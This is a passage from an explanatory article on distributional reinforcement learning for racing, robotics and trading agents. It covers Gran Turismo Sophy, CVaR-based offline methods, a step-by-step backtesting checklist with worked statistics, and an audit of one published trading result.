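Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, provides more direct evidence for quantile critics. It drives in a realistic PlayStation game and chooses its steering and speed ten times a second. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained it with a soft actor-critic method whose critic predicts 32 quantiles (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

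The agent beat three top drivers in separate time trials. Its team of four cars lost the first race event against four human champions by 70 points to 86, but won the rematch by 104 to 52 after further development.

Wurman and colleagues tested the quantile critic by replacing it with an ordinary one. They averaged five training runs on one track and found that the agent would not have beaten the best human there without quantiles. With the quantile critic, the agent won the time trial on that track by only 0.2%, completing its lap in 114.249 seconds against the human's 114.466. A modest improvement could therefore decide whether the agent counted as superhuman.

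The test does not identify the cause of the improvement. Switching from an ordinary critic to a quantile critic changes both the predicted quantity and the loss, so the loss may again be responsible. Using rewards from several steps before relying on the critic's estimate also greatly improved performance.

Like the balloon agent, Sophy maximises an average: its actor is trained on the mean of the critic's return distribution, plus a small bonus for keeping actions random. Its caution comes from penalties in the reward for leaving the track and for collisions. On the fastest track, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent drive very timidly, so Wurman and colleagues added a separate penalty for unsporting collisions.

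Rare situations required special training. Wurman and colleagues worked with a retired competitive driver to select critical race situations, then trained the agent on many variations. They also reserved a fixed share of every training batch for each type of situation, because the agent otherwise tended to forget skills. If the agent lost control during a test, they saved the state from shortly before the mistake and used it as a starting point for later training.

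A successor in *Gran Turismo 7* relies on vision. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that it reached champion-level performance and attributes this to its network design, memory and training regularisation.

### Agents that avoid large losses

Some robot agents optimise tail risk. Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) developed a method that learns from a fixed dataset, so a robot doesn't have to risk accidents while it learns. Their agent imitates the recorded actions and makes limited corrections that raise the CVaR of the predicted return. In simulated robot tasks, it achieved a higher CVaR than risk-neutral methods.

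Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) instead lowered the predicted quantiles of actions outside the dataset. In two simulated navigation tasks, their agent learned to avoid risk even though risk-neutral agents had collected all the data. Both methods optimise the CVaR of the return from the current state, so they have the same weakness as the per-state rule.

An invented example shows what such methods can and cannot do. A robot can walk slowly for a guaranteed reward of 6, or run for a reward of 10 with a 2% chance of a fall, which carries a penalty of 90. If the dataset contains only 50 runs, there is a 36% chance that none of them includes a fall.

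| | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 | 6 |
| Running, true values | 8 | −10 |
| Running, estimated from 50 runs without a fall | 10 | 10 |

With correct estimates, an agent that maximises mean return will run, while one that maximises CVaR will walk. If the dataset contains no falls, both agents will run. Lowering the estimates for actions outside the dataset would not help, because the dataset includes running. A dataset from calm market years creates the same problem.

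CVaR protects against losses that become more frequent. At the 10% level, it equals the lowest average reward the robot could get if no outcome became more than ten times as likely. If the chance of a fall rose from 2% to 20%, the mean reward for running would drop to −10, which equals its original CVaR. But a loss with zero probability in the estimated distribution would still have zero probability after a tenfold increase, so CVaR doesn't protect against it.

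Avoiding large losses need not reduce average performance much, as the Lunar Lander test showed. But the per-state rule can worsen both the mean and CVaR, as it did on Asterix.

### What carries over to markets

The vehicle experiments show that agents trained with quantile critics can use large networks to control complex systems over long periods. A trading agent can use the same networks and losses, but it has far less experience to learn from. Sophy trained for more than 45,000 driving hours, or 1.6 billion decisions at ten per second. Ten million simulated balloon hours contain 200 million decisions at one every three minutes. A trading agent that acts once a day makes only about 2,500 decisions in ten years.

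The physics of a car or a balloon also stays the same after training. Winds change, but they do not respond to the balloon, and past weather provides many examples of similar conditions. In markets, other traders can copy a profitable strategy until it stops working, and a change in regulation or monetary policy can alter how prices behave. Simulated price paths are only as realistic as the model that generates them.

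Rare events are also harder to practise in markets than in games. When Sophy's developers restarted training just before a mistake, the game correctly calculated the consequences of each new action. A trading developer can replay March 2020 with different positions, but the prices always follow the same path, and the agent may memorise it. Varying the path requires a model of how crashes develop, and there have been few crashes to base one on.

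## Testing an agent before it trades

A backtest can make a worthless agent look good if the developer uses information from the test period, leaves out trading costs, reports only the luckiest of many runs, or credits a risk measure with protection that came from smaller positions. The steps below guard against these errors, in the order a developer would take them.

| Step | What the developer does | Sign of failure |
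|---|---|---|
| 1. Split by time | Trains on earlier data, tests on later data and leaves a gap between them | Results drop sharply when the gap widens |
| 2. Fix the settings | Chooses them on a separate validation period and counts every version tried | The winner on validation data has no lead on test data |
| 3. Charge for trading | Deducts spreads, fees and price impact | The profit disappears at a realistic cost or with a short delay |
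| 4. Repeat the training | Trains many agents with different random seeds and reports them all | Identical settings produce both winners and losers |
| 5. Try simple rules | Runs buy-and-hold, equal weights and random trades on the same data | A simple rule does as well |
| 6. Match exposure | Shrinks a risk-neutral agent's positions to the cautious agent's average size | The shrunken agent has an equal or better CVaR |
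| 7. Measure the tail | Gives CVaR a confidence interval and checks the predicted quantiles | The interval includes the CVaR of the simple rule |
| 8. Correct for selection | Computes the deflated Sharpe ratio from the number of trials | The result is below 0.95 |
| 9. Apply stress | Runs the agent through past and invented crises | A loss exceeds the limit |

### Data, settings and costs

In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) applied many of these steps to a stock-trading agent. The agent uses PPO and does not learn a return distribution. Each day it picks 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks and invests all its money in them. They trained it 100 times on data up to 2021, validated it on data from 2022 to 2024, and tested it from January 2025 to July 2026. Buying and holding all 103 stocks gained 240% in the test period. The median agent gained 190%, and 29 of the 100 agents beat buy-and-hold.

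The gap in step 1 should be at least as long as an episode. Without a gap, a 63-day episode that starts on the last day before the split would expose the agent to 62 days of the test period. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) recommends moving the split forward repeatedly, which gives several test periods instead of one. For example, a developer might train on data through 2020 and test on 2021, then train on data through 2021 and test on 2022.

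Information can also leak through the choice of assets. All 103 stocks in Lin and colleagues' study had a price on each of 2,561 days, so none of the companies had failed, and 38 joined the list between April and June 2026, during the test period. The study's conclusions held for the other 65 stocks, but the gain from buy-and-hold fell from 240% to as little as 175% when the researchers added simulated company failures.

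Step 2 matters because a developer who tries many settings will find one that suits the validation years by luck. Lin and colleagues varied eight settings one at a time and chose a learning rate three times as high. Over 100 training runs, the higher rate raised the median lead over the benchmark on validation data from 6.0 to 13.3 percentage points. On test data, 35 agents beat buy-and-hold, up from 29, a difference that chance can easily explain. In the first round, with five runs per setting, they also retrained the unchanged agent as a control. Retraining alone produced a gain of 8.2 points, compared with an apparent gain of 13.4 points for the winning setting.

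Trading costs explain part of the agents' shortfall. The stocks they picked earned 0.015% a day more than the average stock on the list, but trading cost the median agent 0.028% a day. Lin and colleagues charged 0.15% on each purchase or sale, and the agents' advantage would have covered their trading costs only if that rate had been below about 0.08%. The timing of trades also matters. A simple momentum rule, which buys the 15 stocks that have risen most over the past 60 days, gained 308%, but with a one-day delay in trading it gained 215%, less than buy-and-hold.

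*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compared trading agents on identical price paths and changed only the assumptions about how orders execute. The agents' ranking often changed in tests with two assets but was more stable in tests with more assets. For hedging agents, *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026) adds charges for the spread, price impact and turnover to the training objective, because two policies with the same final hedging loss can trade very different amounts.

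### Training runs and fair comparisons

Even with a fixed random seed, training can produce a different agent each time, because a graphics processor may perform calculations in a different order. Lin and colleagues trained five agents with the same seed and settings. The agents' results ranged from 83 points below the benchmark to 307 points above it, a spread 70% as wide as that of all 100 agents. If 29% of agents beat buy-and-hold, a developer who trains five and publishes the best has an 82% chance of reporting one that does.

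*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same problem in games. Agarwal and colleagues found that in comparisons based on five runs per game, a change with no real benefit looked like an improvement more than half of the time. They recommend averaging only the middle half of the runs and giving a confidence interval. A trading desk should also look at the worst runs, since it may end up trading with an agent from one of them.

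To separate stock-picking from trading costs, Lin and colleagues built 200 random portfolios that traded as much as the agents. The portfolios' median gain was 189%, almost the same as the agents' 190%. Before costs, a randomly chosen agent had a 52% chance of beating a randomly chosen portfolio, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 60%. The agents may have had a modest advantage, but the test did not establish one because the interval includes 50%.

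As in the gas-futures study, a cautious agent may lose less only because it holds smaller positions. Suppose a risk-neutral agent holds ten contracts on average, earns 5 a month and has a monthly CVaR of −20, while a cautious agent holds four contracts, earns 1.5 and has a CVaR of −9. Cutting every position of the risk-neutral agent to 40% would also bring its average holding to four contracts, with a profit of 2 and a CVaR of −8. Both figures are better than those of the agent trained on CVaR. This calculation assumes that costs shrink in proportion to position size and that the market allows fractions of a contract.

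In *Beyond Expectation* (2026), risk-averse portfolio agents held positions worth about 110% to 186% of their capital and made money on test data. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents borrowed to build far larger positions and suffered catastrophic losses. A simple cap on borrowing might also have prevented those losses, so the comparison does not show how much the risk measure itself helped.

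### How little a short test reveals about the tail

In a test of 60 trading days, CVaR at 10% is the average of the six worst days. If those days lost 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, CVaR would be −3.2. If one of the losses of 2 had been 20 instead, CVaR would be −6.2. An event with a 1% chance of occurring each day has a 55% chance of not occurring during the test. If the risk limit applies to five-day episodes, the test contains only 12 of them, and the worst one has 83% of the weight in CVaR.

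For a large sample of independent outcomes, the standard error of an estimated CVaR is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{n\,\alpha}}$$

where n is the number of outcomes and s² the variance among the worst share α of them. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The table gives the standard error as a percentage of CVaR for daily P&L that follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a mean of zero.

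| Length of test | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33% | 43% | 58% |
| 250 days (one year) | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| 2,500 days (ten years) | 5% | 7% | 9% |

After 60 days, the interval for CVaR at 10% runs from about one third to five thirds of the true value. At 2.5%, the test contains only 1.5 tail observations on average, so the formula is hardly reliable. Real intervals are even wider because volatile days cluster, and clustered days carry less information than independent ones.

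The bootstrap avoids assuming a particular distribution. The developer draws 60 days at random from the 60 observed, allowing repeats, computes CVaR, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves some of the clustering. To compare two agents, the developer should draw the same days for both, which removes much of the noise they share. But no bootstrap sample can contain a loss larger than the worst one observed, so after a calm test period the interval will understate the risk.

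*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved a PPO hedging agent from simulated prices to real ones. The agent remained competitive with standard hedges, but according to the paper, the yearly samples are too small to support strong statistical claims.

The developer should also measure the same quantity that the limit restricts. The agents in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* train on tail risk averaged over stored observations, but the paper reports the CVaR of whole episodes, so a good training score does not guarantee a good reported result.

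### Checking the predicted quantiles

A short test that counts breaches, which are outcomes below a critic's predicted quantile, has little power to detect a wrong quantile. Over 250 independent trading days, a correct 5% quantile is breached 12.5 times on average, and between 6 and 19 times in roughly 95% of years. If any count in that range passes, a critic with a true breach rate of 8% would still pass almost half of the time. For a 10% quantile tested over 60 days, the acceptable range is 2 to 10 breaches, and a critic with a true breach rate of 15% would pass about 70% of the time.

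These figures assume that outcomes do not overlap, so a critic that predicts P&L over the next 30 trading days gets only about eight independent checks a year. The timing of breaches matters too. If a year's breaches all occur in the same month, the critic has failed to react to rising volatility, even if the total number of breaches is correct.

*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) also describes a check of the whole distribution. For each outcome, the developer calculates the share of the predicted distribution that lies below it. If the predictions are right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 0 and to 1, the predicted distributions are too narrow.

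A critic can pass all these checks and still rank actions badly. Prasad also compared predicted and simulated outcomes in three small games, using the states where a critic predicted the largest differences in risk between its two leading actions. Across QR-DQN, C51 and IQN, the simulations refuted 40 to 95% of these strongest predictions. For QR-DQN in one game, choosing by CVaR at 10% gave the safer action in 81% of these states, compared with 44% when choosing by the mean. In another game, the figures were 34% and 63%. Adjusting the predictions to fit the outcomes helped them pass the check only by shrinking them until they no longer identified any real difference in risk. A trader could run this test only in a simulator.

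### Selection among many trials

The best of many worthless strategies will usually have an impressive Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which recent work on backtesting such as *QuantCortex* (2026) still cites. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

$$S_0=\sigma_S\left[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1{Ne}\Big)\right]$$

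Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, g is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The deflated ratio then compares the best observed ratio S with this benchmark:

$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-k_3S+\frac{k_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right)$$

where T is the number of days, k₃ the skewness (negative if large losses are more common than large gains) and k₄ the kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution, more for heavier tails). S and S₀ are daily ratios.

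Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an agent on two years of data, or 504 days. The yearly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.7, about what chance alone would produce, and the highest is 2.0. When N is 100, the expression in square brackets is 2.53, so on average the best of 100 worthless versions would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.77 (0.7 × 2.53). In daily terms, S is 0.126 and S₀ is 0.112. If the skewness is −1 and the kurtosis is 8, the deflated ratio is 0.62, below the usual requirement of 0.95. If the developer had tested only this version, S₀ would be zero and the deflated ratio would be 0.996. With 100 trials, the best version needs a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.1 to reach 0.95.

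The correction for multiple trials works only if developers count every trial, including discarded rewards, features and α levels, as well as seeds if they pick the best one. Similar versions should count for less than independent ones, so using the raw number of trials can overcorrect. The correction also doesn't protect against rare, large losses that haven't happened yet. For example, a strategy that sells options can have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the first crash. Choosing the agent with the best CVaR from many creates the same selection problem. The safest remedy is a final test period that the developer uses only once.

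Few papers provide enough information for such corrections. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, a field with similar problems to reinforcement learning. Of these, 63% included a buy-and-hold benchmark, but only five papers included all three of trading costs, a safeguard against leaked test data and the number of trials. The audit recommends that papers also state the trading cost at which their result disappears.

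### A plausibility check on a published result

Published figures alone can reveal some problems. *Robust portfolio optimization using tail-risk-aware fuzzy distributional reinforcement learning* (Jing and Zhang, 2026) reports that its agent gained 1,544% in total and 21.22% a year by trading Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft shares from January 2016 to July 2025. The agent combines 51 return quantiles with fuzzy logic, which lets a market belong partly to several categories, such as calm and volatile.

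The paper defines annual return as the compound growth rate. At the reported 21.22% a year, a gain of 1,544%, which multiplies the starting capital by 16.4, would take about 14.5 years. The data cover only 9.5 years, over which the same gain would require a compound rate of about 34%. No other single period would explain the mismatch, because the figures for the four comparison agents imply periods ranging from 12.5 to 14.2 years.

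The figures are consistent if the 21.22% is the average daily gain multiplied by 252, which is also the numerator in the paper's formula for the Sharpe ratio. Total growth then depends on the daily mean, less half the daily variance, and on the number of days. Solving for the number of days gives between 3,469 and 3,471 for all five agents. The period contains 3,470 calendar days but only about 2,380 trading days.

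The simulation may have filled weekends and holidays with price changes of zero, in which case the total could be correct, with a compound rate of 34%. However, CVaR at 5% is 2.06 to 2.08 standard deviations below the mean for every agent, almost exactly as in a normal distribution. With that many zeros, the distance would be about 2.3 even if price changes on trading days were normally distributed. If the series instead has a real gain or loss for every calendar day, it cannot come from US share prices alone, and the same daily figures over 2,380 days would give a total of about 580%. The published tables do not show which explanation is right, but Jing and Zhang promise to release their code within 12 months of publication.

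The design would be weak even if the figures agreed. The total includes 2016 to 2020, the years the agent trained on. Jing and Zhang used one random seed, capped extreme price movements in the data and gave no buy-and-hold result for the four stocks, all of which were already known to have done well. As printed, the training objective subtracts CVaR. Since the paper defines CVaR as the average of the worst rewards, subtracting it favours larger losses.

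### When the market changes

A distribution learned from calm years does not account for a new kind of crisis. On 20 April 2020, the US oil futures contract for May delivery fell from $18.27 to −$37.63 a barrel. An agent trained on earlier prices would have had no negative prices in its training data.

Less dramatic changes can also reverse a result. Lin and colleagues tested the momentum rule with seven look-back periods, from 5 to 250 days. With daily trading, all seven versions beat buy-and-hold in the test period but lost to it in the falling market of 2022.

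Stress scenarios let a developer add crises that the data lack, but someone has to choose their probability. Suppose the worst tenth of months each lose 3, and the developer adds a crisis that loses 30. CVaR at 10% is −5.7 if the crisis has a 1% probability and −8.4 if it has a 2% probability. Data from calm periods can't establish which probability is right. An agent can also do well in every invented crisis and fail in a real one.

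Robust objectives train the agent against the worst distribution within a set distance of the learned one. Gao and colleagues pursued a related idea by adding an opponent that interferes during training. A crisis that adds 30 to the loss in 1% of outcomes moves the distribution by a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.3, so a set distance of 0.1 would not cover it. A set distance of 0.3 would, but it could lower the CVaR at 10% of any position by up to 3, which may lead the agent never to trade.

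Jing and Zhang adjust the distance using the entropy of volatility over the past 50 days. Entropy measures how varied volatility has been rather than how high. So after 50 days of uniformly extreme volatility, entropy would be zero and the protection would fall to its minimum.

Limits enforced outside the agent do not depend on its predictions. *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2026) places a loss budget and a cash rule in a separate layer that controls the trades. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) enforces its override thresholds in fixed code because the language model that reviews risk does not always produce the same result.

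Such limits can reduce profit. In *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios* (2026), a hedge that lowered exposure to the market reduced final wealth in most tests, partly because the market rose on average. A limit on the number of contracts doesn't cap the loss. Ten oil contracts of 1,000 barrels each would have lost $559,000 on that April day. An order to sell after a set loss may not be filled until the price has fallen much further.

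### Live trading and supervision

Banks disclose little about the learning methods they use in live trading. Some of the researchers behind deep hedging worked at JP Morgan, and the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Derivatives house of the year* (2022) that the bank's "big bet on AI is delivering results". In 2020, Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, a platform for executing share orders, which it said used deep reinforcement learning.

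No bank is publicly known to trade with a distributional critic. Deep hedging, the best-documented method, has no critic, so evidence that it works in a bank would support direct optimisation rather than distributional learning. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that deep hedging counts as reinforcement learning even without a critic.

Practitioners' public comments in late 2026 are mostly about language models. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks are using models such as Claude to build bots that quickly answer currency clients' price requests. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

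Supervisors already check banks' risk models by counting breaches. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk must stop using its own model for capital if, within 12 months, it has more than 12 losses beyond VaR at 1% or more than 30 beyond VaR at 2.5%. An accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6 breaches, respectively, so the rule detects only large errors. The rule also tests the desk's risk model, not the agent that chooses the trades, so a desk could pass while its agent relies on a poor critic. European Union rules for algorithmic trading apply more directly to the agent. Since 2018, they have required firms to test their algorithms before use, set limits on orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.
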